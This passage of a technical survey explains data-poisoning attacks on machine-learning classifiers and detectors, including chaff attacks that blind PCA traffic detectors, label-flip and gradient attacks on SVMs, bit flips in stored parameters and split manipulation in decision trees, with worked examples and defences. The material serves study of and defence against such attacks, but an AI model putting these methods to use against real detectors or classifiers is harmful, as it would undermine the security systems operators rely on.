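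Whether 15 per cent is a lot depends on how much traffic the site receives. If a server receives 1,000 honest requests a day, the attacker needs to send between 58 and 179 a day, which almost anyone can do. If it receives ten million, the attacker needs to send between 580,000 and 1.8 million. Kloft and Laskov reasonably saw this requirement as a serious obstacle on busy sites, but it gives small sites very little protection.

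The limit also depends on the assumption that the detector accepts every honest point throughout the attack. But once the mean has moved, some honest points lie outside the radius, and the detector rejects them. Rejected points no longer pull the mean back, so the attacker's share of the accepted points rises, the mean moves further, and the detector rejects more honest points.

Kloft and Laskov's longer report, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), deals with this by capping the false-alarm rate. If the detector begins to reject more than a fraction α of honest traffic, the operator restores an earlier state and switches off updating. The limit on the shift is then

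(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

If the attacker controls 15 per cent of the traffic and the false-alarm rate is capped at 0.5 per cent, the limit rises only from 0.176R to 0.182R. With a cap of 5 per cent it would be 0.238R, so the cap has to be low. The operator also needs a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate before each update, and Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, perhaps for a day, until there is enough to make that estimate.

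An attacker who pushes hard enough to trigger the cap stops the detector from learning. If normal traffic then changes, the detector will raise more and more false alarms, which is a milder kind of availability attack.

### Slow poisoning of a traffic detector

A group at Berkeley and Intel studied a more realistic detector, which monitors a whole backbone network for floods of traffic. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues published the first results in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008). They used recorded traffic from Abilene, an American research network, with each of 54 links measured every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week.

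The detector works because traffic on different links usually rises and falls together. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which the 54 measurements vary most, and the detector treats the four strongest as normal variation. It subtracts the part of each new set of measurements that these four directions account for, and raises an alarm if the remainder is large.

An attacker who plans to flood one route through the network can prepare by adding junk traffic, or chaff, to that route while the detector is collecting training data. The chaff should be irregular, because PCA selects the directions in which traffic varies most. Suppose traffic has a variance of 100 on one route and 1 on a second, and the detector keeps only the strongest direction. Adding a steady 10 units of chaff to the second route leaves its variance unchanged, but chaff that switches at random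 between 0 and 20 units, which has the same average, raises the variance to 101. PCA then selects the second route as the normal direction, and a later flood along it leaves almost no remainder.

On clean data, the detector missed 4 per cent of the simulated floods. An attacker who increased traffic along the chosen route by an average of 4 per cent for one week doubled this miss rate, and a 10 per cent increase raised it to 24 per cent. The most effective chaff in these tests was heavier when the link was already busy, so the attacker needed to observe only the link where the chaff entered. In their later account of the same line of work, Huang and colleagues report that a 10 per cent increase in traffic raised the miss rate from 3.67 to 28 per cent.

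Even at 28 per cent, the detector catches most of the floods. The attacker does better by spreading the chaff over several weeks, which the Berkeley group called a Boiling Frog attack. The detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding anything it flagged as anomalous. In the first week, a small amount of chaff gets through this filter, where a large amount might not. It makes the next week's detector slightly more tolerant of chaff, so the attacker can then add a little more. With traffic rising by 5 per cent a week, Rubinstein and colleagues reached a 50 per cent chance of evasion after three weeks. Huang and colleagues compared weekly growth rates of between 1 and 15 per cent and found that faster growth defeats the detector within a few weeks, while slower growth takes many weeks but is harder to notice.

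Adding more principal components did not protect the detector. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) therefore replaced ordinary PCA with a robust method for finding the normal directions. Robust methods use a measure of spread that a minority of extreme values can hardly affect. For example, the nine traffic measurements 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12 have a variance of 1.3 and a median distance from the median of 1. If the attacker adds 40 units to the last measurement, the variance rises to 177, but the median distance is still 1. The robust detector resisted the poisoning and raised fewer false alarms than the poisoned PCA detector.

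An attacker who can add chaff in more than half of the measurement intervals can still move the median. With robust statistics, though, the attacker has to send more chaff for longer, which increases the chance that somebody notices.

All of these tests used recorded traffic, which doesn't react to the attacker. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* covers neural networks that learn online from industrial control systems, such as those in factories and power plants. It raises the possibility that the industrial process will respond to the false readings, which could make the poisoning less effective and easier to detect. Results from recorded data may therefore overstate the threat to such systems.

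### Learned signatures and labelled streams

Unlike anomaly detectors, which learn without labels, some security systems assume that certain traffic is malicious and learn to recognize it. This lets an attacker write the training examples directly. Huang and colleagues describe an attack by Newsome and others on Polygraph, a system that learned to recognize computer worms. One of its methods looked for features shared by all samples of a worm and blocked traffic containing every one of them. The attacker adds irrelevant features to early copies of the worm, and Polygraph includes them in its rule. Later copies omit those features, so they no longer match. Newsome and colleagues also caused another part of Polygraph to block harmless traffic by adding features of that traffic to the worm.

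Burkard and Lagesse (2017), in *Analysis of Causative Attacks Against SVMs Learning from Data Streams*, studied a targeted attack on a support vector machine that keeps learning from a stream of labelled examples. They examined how the usual performance measures respond during the attack and proposed a new measure for detecting it.

The nearest-mean classifier from earlier shows how monitoring accuracy can fail to reveal an attack. It has negative examples at 1, 2 and 3, positive examples at 7, 8 and 9, and a threshold of 5. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label an input at 6 as negative instead of positive. Adding one point at 14 with a negative label raises the negative mean from 2 to 5 and the threshold to 6.5. The classifier now labels the input at 6 as negative but still gets all six clean examples right, so an operator who monitors only its accuracy on those examples will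 see no change.

Barreno and colleagues had suggested testing a retrained detector on known intrusions, variants of them and random points similar to them. In the example, a test point at 6 would reveal the change. But the operator doesn't know which input the attacker is targeting, so the test set helps only if it happens to cover the region around that input.

### Imitate first, then mislabel

An attacker with no knowledge of a classifier's internals can sometimes still choose effective false labels by using a surrogate model. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Black-Box API Attacks with Limited Training Data* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2019) described such an attack on classifiers offered as online services. The attacker trains the surrogate to imitate the service, using the labels it returns, and then uses the surrogate to decide which false labels to submit as feedback.

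Their target was a public service that labels short texts as subjective or objective and allows 1,000 free queries a day. The imitation disagreed with the service on 25.8 per cent of test tweets when trained on 3,000 labelled tweets, and on 45 per cent when trained on only 100, which is little better than guessing.

To avoid making thousands of queries, they trained a second pair of neural networks on the 100 real examples. One network generates artificial examples, the other classifies examples as real or artificial, and both improve in the process. Adding 100 artificial examples to the 100 real ones reduced the disagreement to 27.4 per cent, but adding 300 raised it to 31.8 per cent. Shi and colleagues attribute the increase to errors in some of the artificial labels.

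For the causative attack, the imitation gives each of 1,000 texts a confidence score for its label. The attacker flips the labels of the 100 texts with the most extreme scores, half from each end, and submits all 1,000 for retraining. These texts lie far from the classifier's boundary, so fitting their false labels requires a much larger change than fitting false labels on texts near it. After retraining, the new classifier disagreed with the original on 48 per cent of the texts.

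That figure is weaker evidence of the attack's effect than it seems. For this test they used the imitation that already disagreed with the service on 31.8 per cent of texts. They don't explain how they retrained a public service that somebody else runs, and they report no comparison with a classifier retrained on unflipped labels. If the retrained classifier was a version of the imitation, much of the 48 per cent could be the imitation's own error. They also measured disagreement with the original classifier and had no independently correct labels, so the loss of accuracy is unknown. The queries show that an attacker can build a rough imitation with few resources, but it is unclear how much damage the false feedback adds. The attack is possible only if the service learns from its customers' labels.

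### The record from deployed systems

Some services learn this way. Google has described attempts in 2017 and 2018 to skew Gmail's spam classifier through mass user reports. This is probably the clearest known case of attackers using feedback labels against a classifier in everyday use. Huang and colleagues had anticipated the problem in 2011. People who run a spam filter on their own mail have no reason to mislabel it, but anyone can open a webmail account, and a spammer with enough accounts can report spam as legitimate.

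Shared collections of malware give attackers a similar opportunity. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that security companies often gather training examples from public repositories and from honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attacks. An attacker without access to a company's database can still send files to either. The paper argues that this opportunity exists but describes no incident. VirusTotal, the malware service on Vassilev and colleagues' list of poisoned systems, is a documented case. The list also includes the chatbot Tay, which generated text and was not a classifier.

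Few such attacks are on record, although researchers have analysed the threat since 2006, possibly because the attacks really are uncommon. In 2011, Huang and colleagues observed that spammers' known attacks on working filters were mostly exploratory attacks, in which they disguised suspicious words or added innocent ones. This is to be expected, since a spammer can rewrite a message in minutes and see at once whether it gets through. Poisoning requires supplying a sustained share of the training data and perhaps waiting weeks, and the next retraining on clean data may undo it. Graham-Cumming's attempt to dilute a spam filter's statistics had shown how little poisoning can achieve.

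Alternatively, the known cases may be the clumsy ones. A flood of user reports is noticeable because of its volume, but the attacks that worked best in the laboratory leave fewer visible signs. A Boiling Frog attack keeps each week's chaff close to the level that the detector learned the week before, and a targeted attack can leave accuracy on clean examples unchanged. Because honest traffic also drifts, an operator who notices a change in the classifier may be unable to tell that somebody caused it. Companies also have obvious reasons not to disclose that outsiders have manipulated the training of their security products.

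The second reading is hard to refute, because almost any number of undetected attacks would fit the same evidence. But it limits what anyone can conclude from how short the list is. The Gmail case shows that attackers will try to corrupt a classifier's feedback when the service makes this easy and the reward is large enough, but not how often they try elsewhere or how often they succeed.

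## Support vector machines, from 2011

An attacker can calculate by hand how far one new point moves a running mean. The effect of a new point on a support vector machine (SVM) is harder to calculate, because an SVM finds its boundary by solving an optimization problem, and many of the training examples end up having no effect on the result. In 2011 researchers began to calculate which examples an attacker should falsify, and others later adapted their methods to logistic regression and neural networks.

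### How the training examples fix the boundary

Give each training example a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. A linear SVM computes f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds the weights and b is the offset, and labels x positive if f(x) is zero or more. In the usual soft-margin form, training means solving

minimize over w and b: ½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

Each term of the sum is the hinge loss of one example. It is zero if f(xᵢ) has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and otherwise it grows in proportion to the shortfall. The strip between f = −1 and f = 1 is the margin, and smaller weights make it wider. The constant C sets how heavily violations of the margin count against its width. The solution always has the form

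w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0

An example that lies beyond the margin on its own side has αᵢ = 0, so deleting it would not move the boundary. The support vectors, which are the examples with αᵢ above zero, lie on the edge of the margin, inside it, or on the wrong side of the boundary. An attack point must lie in one of these places to have any effect.

Suppose there is one feature, with negative examples at −2 and −1 and positive ones at 1 and 2. If C is large enough to rule out margin violations (a hard margin), the boundary lies at 0, halfway between the closest opposite examples. Adding a positive example at 5 doesn't move the boundary, although it would shift that of a nearest-mean classifier. But adding one at −0.5 moves the boundary to −0.75, halfway between −1 and −0.5. An input at −0.6, previously classified as negative, is now classified as positive.

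This shift requires α = 8 for the added point. With C = 1 that is impossible, and the boundary moves only to −0.5. C therefore caps the weight α of a single example, but the example's pull on w is α times its position, and C does not limit the position. The table shows the solutions for C = 1:

| Added positive example | w | b | Boundary | Errors on the four clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
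| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.5 | 0 |
| At −3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.5 | 0 |
| At −10 | 0 | 1 | None: every input is positive | 2 |

The point at −10 has an α of only about 0.55, well under the cap. But the product of that α and the point's position is large enough to cancel the contributions of all four clean examples, so the learned weight is zero.

SVMs with curved boundaries replace the product xᵢ·x with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The common radial kernel, exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), never exceeds 1, so one training example can change f(x) directly by at most C, however far away it lies. Some researchers therefore recommended bounded kernels as a protection against corrupted data. These kernels limit the effect of distant points, which an attacker who flips labels doesn't need.

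### Choosing which labels to flip

The first study of such an attacker was *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov. They generated many sets of label flips at random and kept the one that caused the most errors. They weighted the random choice towards examples that the clean SVM classified with confidence, because a false label turns an example with no influence into a support vector. They also weighted it towards flips that would tilt the boundary in the same direction.

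Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, stated the underlying problem exactly. Let zᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips the label of example i and 0 if not, and let cᵢ be the cost of that flip. The attacker wants to

maximize over z: the loss on test data of the classifier trained with labels yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ), subject to Σ cᵢzᵢ ≤ the budget

There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao and his co-authors tried an exhaustive search on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month. Flipping one label at a time is fast but unreliable, because each flip changes the classifier and therefore which flip would be best next.

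They therefore replaced the problem with an easier one. The attacker looks for false labels that the original classifier fits badly but a newly trained classifier fits well. If such labels exist, the learner will move a long way from its original solution to fit them. In symbols, the attacker chooses the falsified training set S′ to

minimize g(S′, f_S′) − g(S′, f_S)

where f_S is the classifier trained on the clean set S, f_S′ is the one trained on S′, and g adds the loss on S′ to the penalty on large weights.

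Each label must still be either flipped or left alone, and the algorithm, ALFA, relaxes that constraint too. It enters each example in the training set twice, once with each label, and the two copies share a total weight of 1. It then alternates between two standard problems: training an SVM with the weights fixed, and, with the SVM fixed, shifting weight towards the false labels that the new SVM fits much better than the old one did. ALFA converges after five to ten rounds, then flips the labels whose false copies have the most weight. The whole calculation takes about three seconds for 300 examples.

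They compared ALFA with flipping random labels, the labels nearest the boundary and the labels furthest from it. On ten public data sets, they measured how many training labels the attacker must flip before the classifier is wrong half the time, which is no better than guessing on their balanced test sets. With 200 training examples, the averages over the ten sets are:

| Which labels the attacker flips | Linear kernel | Radial kernel |
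|---|---|---|
| Nearest the boundary | 71% | 63% |
| Random | 42% | 27% |
| Furthest from the boundary | 28% | 17% |
| Chosen by ALFA | 27% | 11% |

The optimization clearly helps with the radial kernel but makes little difference with the linear one, where ALFA needed fewer flips than the furthest-first rule on five data sets, the same number on one and more on four. The small difference is unsurprising because ALFA's first round selects exactly the labels furthest from the boundary, and only later rounds can select others.

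The figures for the radial kernel probably exaggerate the danger. The share of labels an attacker had to flip rose with the size of the training set, from an average of 8 per cent with 100 examples to 13 per cent with 300. On one data set, randomly flipping under 7 per cent of the labels was enough to reduce the classifier to guessing, which suggests that it was not working well before the attack.

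In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) tuned their SVMs by cross-validation and trained them on 500 examples. Optimized flips of 20 per cent of the labels brought the error close to 50 per cent, while the simple rules hardly reached 30 per cent. The furthest-first rule again did rather well against linear SVMs. The most damaging attack overall started from random single flips and grew them into groups that worked well together, but it took much longer to compute.

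They also tested the advice about bounded kernels. On artificial data with a curved boundary between the classes, flipping 20 of 200 labels raised the error of an SVM with a radial kernel from 2.5 to 21.75 per cent. The attacker changed no features, so limiting the influence of distant points didn't help. A flexible boundary may even be more vulnerable, because a few false labels can bend it locally, while a straight boundary would have to move as a whole.

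The 2011 paper also proposed a defence, a correction to the matrix of kernel values that makes the SVM less sensitive to wrong labels. Xiao and colleagues attacked it with ALFA in 2012. The corrected SVM resisted random label flips, but flips chosen by an attacker still degraded it badly. *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* attributes the weakness to SVMs basing their decisions on a subset of their training examples, and proposes a different kind of SVM as a countermeasure.

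### Following the gradient with one added point

A label flip is an all-or-nothing choice, but an attacker who adds an example can place it anywhere. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed how to find a good position by moving the point in small steps. The attacker fixes the false label y_c, draws a validation set of ordinary examples, and looks for the features x_c that

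maximize L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ))

The sum runs over the validation set, and f is the SVM trained on the original data plus the attack point. Trying every position would mean retraining the SVM each time, so the attacker uses the conditions that any trained SVM satisfies. The value of yᵢ f(xᵢ) is 1 for each support vector on the edge of the margin, and the sum of αᵢyᵢ over the training set is zero. If the attack point moves slightly, the α values and b must change so that these equations still hold. This gives one linear equation per support vector on the edge, plus one for the sum. Solving them shows how the trained SVM changes with the move, and therefore the direction in which L rises fastest.

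The full method has five steps:

1. Copy an example from the class under attack and give it the opposite label.
2. Train the SVM with this point included.
3. Calculate the direction in which the validation loss rises fastest.
4. Move the point a small distance in that direction and update the SVM.
5. Repeat from step 3 until the loss stops rising or the point reaches the edge of the permitted region.

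In the hard-margin example, the added positive at −0.5 and the negative at −1 lie on the edges of the margin, so f must remain 1 at the added point and −1 at the negative. If the attacker moves the added point to −0.6, the linear equations predict a boundary at −0.79, and retraining puts it at −0.80. The prediction gets worse for larger moves and fails when an example becomes or stops being a support vector, so the attacker takes small steps.

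The method can find a poor local maximum. For example, suppose the search runs on the same data with C = 1 and starts from a copy of −1 with a positive label. The boundary stays at −0.5 for every position of the attack point between about −0.33 and −3.33, so the gradient is zero and the search stops at once, although a point at −4 would make the classifier label everything positive. The boundary doesn't move because two support vectors are enough to fix the only weight and the offset. An SVM with hundreds of weights is usually less constrained.

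Biggio and his co-authors tested the method on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, with the pairs 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. Each image has 784 pixels, and they trained each linear SVM on only 100 images. In the runs they show, adding a single attack image raised the error from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The attack image also came to look more like the digit it was falsely labelled as. For example, the lower part of a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened, and the lower loop of a 9 labelled as an 8 became rounder.

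Adding more attack images one at a time raised the error further, though results varied widely between random training sets. Each run began with a mislabelled digit and the error rose from there, so the method clearly beat simple mislabelling. But a single image has unusually strong influence when there are 784 weights and only 100 examples, so the result does not carry over to a training set of realistic size.

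### Bilevel optimization

Both the label flips and the gradient attack contain one optimization problem inside another. The attacker chooses the data, knowing that the learner will then choose the best parameters for them. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, wrote this down for any learner that minimizes an objective O:

minimize over D: R(θ) + E(D, D₀), where θ minimizes O(D, θ)

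D₀ is the clean training set, D is the altered one, and θ denotes the learned parameters. R measures how far these parameters are from what the attacker wants, and E measures how much the attacker has changed the training set. Setting R to the negative of the validation loss and letting the attacker add one point gives the 2012 attack.

Solved directly, this is very slow, since each candidate D requires a full training run. Mei and Zhu replace the inner problem with its optimality conditions, known as the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. For a smooth convex objective without constraints, the parameters are optimal exactly when the gradient of O with respect to θ is zero. "θ minimizes O" then becomes an ordinary equation, and the two problems become one. The equation also determines how θ changes with the data:

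dθ/dD = −(∂²O/∂θ²)⁻¹ · ∂²O/∂θ∂D

In the nearest-mean classifier, a simple case, θ is the mean of a class, and setting the gradient of Σ(θ − xᵢ)² to zero gives nθ = Σxᵢ. Moving one of n examples therefore moves the mean by 1/n of that amount. If the negative examples are at 1, 2, 3 and a planted 20, moving the planted example by 1 moves the mean by 1/4. Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, has no such formula for θ, but the attacker can still calculate the derivative in the same way and use it for gradient descent.

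In one experiment, an SVM learned to separate better wines from worse ones using 11 measurements of each of 1,600 wines. The attacker could change any wine's measurements but not its label, and wanted the SVM to rely almost entirely on alcohol content. The method reached the desired weights with an effort score of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler attack. In another experiment, the attacker made a logistic regression spam filter ignore the word "credit". The optimal attack lowered the word's frequency in spam and raised it in legitimate mail, with an effort score of 232. Deleting the word from every message would have required an effort score of 390.

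These attackers aimed for particular weights, so the experiments do not measure lost accuracy. They also show that the best attack depends on how effort is defined. Mei and Zhu's score adds up squared changes, which favours small alterations to many examples. When they penalized absolute changes instead, in a related line-fitting problem, the best attack altered a single data point.

The replacement is exact only for convex learners, and it requires data that can change continuously, so it does not cover label flips. The resulting single problem can still have many local optima. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) notes that gradient-based attacks often get stuck in bad local optima.

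*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) seeks better solutions by reformulating the problem for logistic regression. It tests this approach on eight data sets, including spam, breast cancer diagnoses and banknotes, with budgets of 5 to 20 per cent. The paper distinguishes between showing that poisoning degrades a classifier, which takes only a good attack that a local search can find, and showing how bad the worst case is, which takes the best attack.

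### How much the attacker needs to know

All of these are white-box attacks. Mei and Zhu call full knowledge of the learning algorithm a strong assumption. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov call knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic and suggest using a surrogate training set instead, but their experiments all use the victim's own. In 2015, Xiao and colleagues left the study of attackers with limited knowledge to future work.

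The digit experiments answer a small part of the objection. The attacker optimized the image against 500 validation examples, and the error also rose on separate test images. So the attacker doesn't need to know which inputs the classifier will face later, only what they are generally like. The attacker may still need the training data, because the position of the attack point depends on the existing support vectors.

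The one-dimensional example suggests that how much an attacker needs to know about the training data depends on the attack. To shift a hard-margin boundary as far as possible while keeping the classes separable, the attacker has to place a positive just to the right of the nearest negative, and so must know where that negative is. Suppose it is at −1, but the attacker estimates from a separate sample that it is at −1.2 and places a positive at −1.1. The classes are then inseparable, so the hard-margin problem has no solution, and a soft-margin learner with C = 1 moves its boundary only to −0.5. To disable the soft-margin classifier, however, the attacker needs to know only that ordinary inputs lie within two units of zero, because a positive at −10 works wherever they lie in that range. Knowledge seems to matter most where the features have narrow limits and the attacker cannot compensate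 for errors by using more extreme values.

An attacker without detailed knowledge may also need to flip very few labels to change one decision. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only flip labels and knows only that the victim uses a linear classifier. It considers the smallest number of flips that would allow some linear classifier to fit all the resulting training labels and give one chosen input the class the attacker wants.

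Finding this number is NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist, and they compute lower and upper bounds instead. For the lower bound, they divide the training set into parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. A classifier that works for the whole set also works for every part, so the sum can't exceed the true number. They get the upper bound from a modified training procedure.

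In tests on 15 public data sets, the average number of label flips needed was in some cases as low as 3 per cent of the labels. For one handwritten 0, changing the labels of two training images out of thousands made it possible to classify the digit as a 4. However, the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, and the victim's learner may produce a different one. Gupta and colleagues report that flipping more labels than their bounds indicate significantly affects how trained classifiers label the chosen input.

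### Steering a classifier to chosen parameters

An attacker can also first choose a bad classifier as a target and then find training data that make the learner produce it. In 2020 Suya and colleagues gave a method with a guarantee for the second step. The attacker trains a classifier on the current data and finds the input and label on which its loss most exceeds the target's. The attacker adds this point to the training set, which raises the current classifier's training loss more than the target's, then retrains and repeats.

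For convex losses with suitable regularization, the attacker can bring the trained classifier as close to the target as they like, provided that some training data could produce the target. The largest remaining difference in loss shrinks roughly in proportion to (log T)/T, where T is the number of added points. The attacker does not have to fix the number of points in advance.

They also derived a minimum number of poisoned points that the attacker needs. On the clean data, the target has a higher loss than the classifier the learner would otherwise choose, and the poisoned points must make up the difference. If the total difference is 60 and each point can reduce it by at most 3, the attacker needs at least 20 points. The full formula adds terms for the penalty on large weights.

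The experiments used much larger training sets than the 100 digits of 2012. One was the full MNIST set of 1s and 7s. Another was Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs from which a neural network has already extracted 2,048 features. For linear SVMs they report:

| Training set | Added points | Share of the clean set | Error before | Error after | Proven minimum number of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
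| Dogfish (1,800 images) | 32 | 1.8% | 1.5% | 10.2% | 15 |
| Dogfish | 169 | 9.4% | 1.5% | 28.3% | 83 |
| MNIST 1 and 7 (13,007 images) | 1,737 | 13.4% | 1.1% | 5.4% | 874 |
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 6,192 | 47.6% | 1.1% | 14.1% | 4,904 |

On the full digit set, an attacker using this method adds more than 6,000 images to do roughly the damage that one image did to an SVM trained on 100. The proven minimum applies to producing this classifier, and a different bad classifier might require fewer added images. Even so, the contrast shows how much the early result depended on the small training set.

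A third experiment used census records, known as the Adult data, and aimed the attack at one group of people. The SVM had correctly classified everyone in the group as having a low income. After the attacker added 1,866 points to the 15,682 in the training data, the SVM classified only 0.5 per cent of the group correctly. The attacker provably needed at least 1,667 added points to reach the target, so this attack was close to the best possible for that target.

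### Why some data resist poisoning

The effect of poisoning varies across other data sets too, not only between dogs and digits. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four of the strongest known attacks on linear SVMs, adding poisoned points equal to 3 per cent of the clean set. The error rose by more than 30 percentage points on spam from the Enron collection, by about 9 on Dogfish, and by less than 4 on the digit pairs 1–7 and 6–9. The attacks were also ineffective on the Adult data. All four did about equally well on any one data set, so the choice of attack does not explain these differences.

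The clean error rate doesn't explain them either. Removing the 3 per cent of Enron messages nearest the boundary left the rest just as vulnerable. The Adult data are hard to poison even though linear classifiers make many errors on them.

Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack for classes with bell-shaped distributions in one dimension, and derived upper limits on the damage for more general data. A linear learner resists poisoning if, along the direction in which it separates the classes, the classes lie far apart, each class has little spread, and the region in which the attacker may place points is small.

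In the one-dimensional example with C = 1, an added positive has to lie at −4 or beyond to make the classifier label everything positive. If inputs may only range from −3 to 3, no such point is allowed, and a positive at −3 causes no errors. If the classes were further apart, at ±3 and ±4 instead of ±1 and ±2, the attack point would have to lie at −10 or beyond. Spread matters because the same shift of the boundary crosses more examples in a diffuse class than in a compact one.

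These findings largely account for the measured differences, and they suggest two defences. Better features can push the classes apart, and filters that remove extreme points shrink the permitted region, although some attackers design their points to pass such filters. But the results concern overall accuracy. On the Adult data, adding 3 per cent of points did little to reduce it, yet with about 12 per cent an attacker could reverse the decisions for one chosen group.

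The choice of test data also affects comparisons between learners. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares label flips and backdoors on linear SVMs, logistic regression and random forests, using MNIST and a similar set of clothing images. It tests them all under one protocol, which is useful because earlier studies differed in their data and budgets. But if some digit pairs are unusually hard to poison, results on digits may understate the risk to a spam filter.

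### Altering a trained machine

The linear SVM for MNIST digits stores 785 numbers: 784 weights and the offset. Changing the offset shifts every input's score by the same amount, which moves the boundary without tilting it. If the new offset is larger than any value w·x can take, all inputs get the same label. Changing one weight shifts an input's score in proportion to the matching feature. In a spam filter, changing the weight of a rare word affects only messages that contain it.

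Inverting a single bit of a trained parameter can be enough to cause errors. The clean classifier in the one-dimensional example has w = 1 and b = 0. Inverting the sign bit of w changes it to −1, and the classifier then gets all four examples wrong. In the 32-bit floating-point format, inverting the highest exponent bit of b changes it from 0 to 2. This moves the boundary to −2, so both negative examples are classified as positive.

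In an SVM with a radial kernel, the stored coefficient of each support vector is αᵢyᵢ. Training keeps every α at or below C, but nothing enforces this limit afterwards, and inverting the highest exponent bit of a 0.5 stored in memory produces about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Because the kernel is positive everywhere, this one support vector outweighs all the others, and the classifier assigns that vector's class to any input x for which γ‖xᵢ − x‖² is below about 88. The kernel's decay with distance would confine the effect of a smaller change mainly to inputs near that support vector, but it does not contain a change this large.

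These effects follow from the formulas and the number format. No known study tests deliberate memory faults on a trained support vector machine, so it is unknown how often a fault that an attacker can produce in practice would hit a bit that matters.

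## Decision trees and forests, from 2015

The gradient attacks on support vector machines work because a small change to a training example usually moves the learned boundary a little. In a decision tree, most small changes to the training data leave the predictions as they were, but one more change can replace an entire branch. This may be why attacks designed for trees came late. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) presented what they describe as the first white-box attack on trees in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, twelve years after the gradient attack on support vector machines. Throughout that time, trees remained among the most effective classifiers for tabular data.

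### How a tree chooses its splits

A decision tree sends each input through a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold. The input goes left if the feature is at or below the threshold and right if it is above. This repeats until the input reaches a leaf, which stores a class.

Training starts with the whole training set in a single leaf. The learner measures how well each available pair of feature and threshold would separate the classes, and splits the leaf using the best one. It then repeats this separately for the examples on each side, and stops when no split helps or the tree reaches a set depth. Each leaf predicts the majority class of its training examples.

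Many learners measure separation by entropy. If a share p of the examples in a set D is positive, then

H(D) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 0 if all the examples belong to one class and 1 if the classes are equally common. The information gain of a split is the entropy before it minus the weighted average of the entropies on its two sides:

G = H(D) − (|D_left|/|D|) H(D_left) − (|D_right|/|D|) H(D_right)

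Other learners use Gini impurity, which for two classes is 2p(1 − p), in much the same way.

The gain from a split depends only on how many examples of each class lie on each side. Moving an example along a feature leaves these counts unchanged until it passes another example, and then they jump. Bilevel optimization, which let the attacker calculate how a support vector machine responds to its data, therefore has no useful gradient here. The learner also chooses the best split at each node without considering later splits, so the tree is not the solution to a single overall optimization problem.

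### How one flip changes the tree

Calzavara and his co-authors illustrate the effect of a label flip with 11 training examples. The best split puts 4 positives and 1 negative on the left and 2 positives and 4 negatives on the right. The entropy is 0.99 before the split and averages 0.83 after it, so the gain is about 0.16. It doesn't matter which particular example the attacker flips, only its class and its side, so there are four cases:

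| Label flipped | Left side afterwards | Right side afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 positive, 1 negative | 2 positive, 4 negative | 0.16 |
| A positive on the left | 3 positive, 2 negative | 2 positive, 4 negative | 0.05 |
| A negative on the left | 5 positive | 2 positive, 4 negative | 0.44 |
| A positive on the right | 4 positive, 1 negative | 1 positive, 5 negative | 0.31 |
| A negative on the right | 4 positive, 1 negative | 3 positive, 3 negative | 0.07 |

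An attacker can use a flip that lowers the gain to weaken the winning split, and one that raises it to promote a split that the learner would otherwise have rejected. A single flip can do both at once. Suppose the 11 examples have two yes-or-no features, A and B, and the split above is the one on A:

| | B is no | B is yes |
|---|---|---|
| A is no | 3 positive, 1 negative | 1 positive |
| A is yes | 1 positive, 1 negative | 1 positive, 3 negative |

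Splitting on B has a gain of only 0.05, so the learner splits on A. The attacker then flips the label of the only positive example in the top right cell. The gain for A falls to 0.05 and the gain for B rises to 0.16, so the learner splits on B instead. If the tree stops there, it classifies three of the 11 examples differently than before, including two whose labels the attacker didn't change.

In a larger tree with more features, the change also affects the later splits, because the learner chooses each one using only the examples on one side of the split above it, and three examples have now changed sides.

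### From instability to general-purpose attacks

Researchers knew about this instability well before they studied it as a weakness attackers could exploit. Li and Belford published a study of it in 2002. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) point out in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* that most researchers in this area treated a tree as a set of rules for people to read, and studied when those rules would survive small changes to the data.

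Early poisoning studies that included trees used attacks that work on any learner. In 2015, Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues tested such attacks on five healthcare data sets and six learning algorithms, including trees, in *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*. Some of the attacks need only summary statistics of the training set, and some work without access to it, though less well. As a countermeasure, they proposed monitoring a classifier's accuracy measures for unexpected changes.

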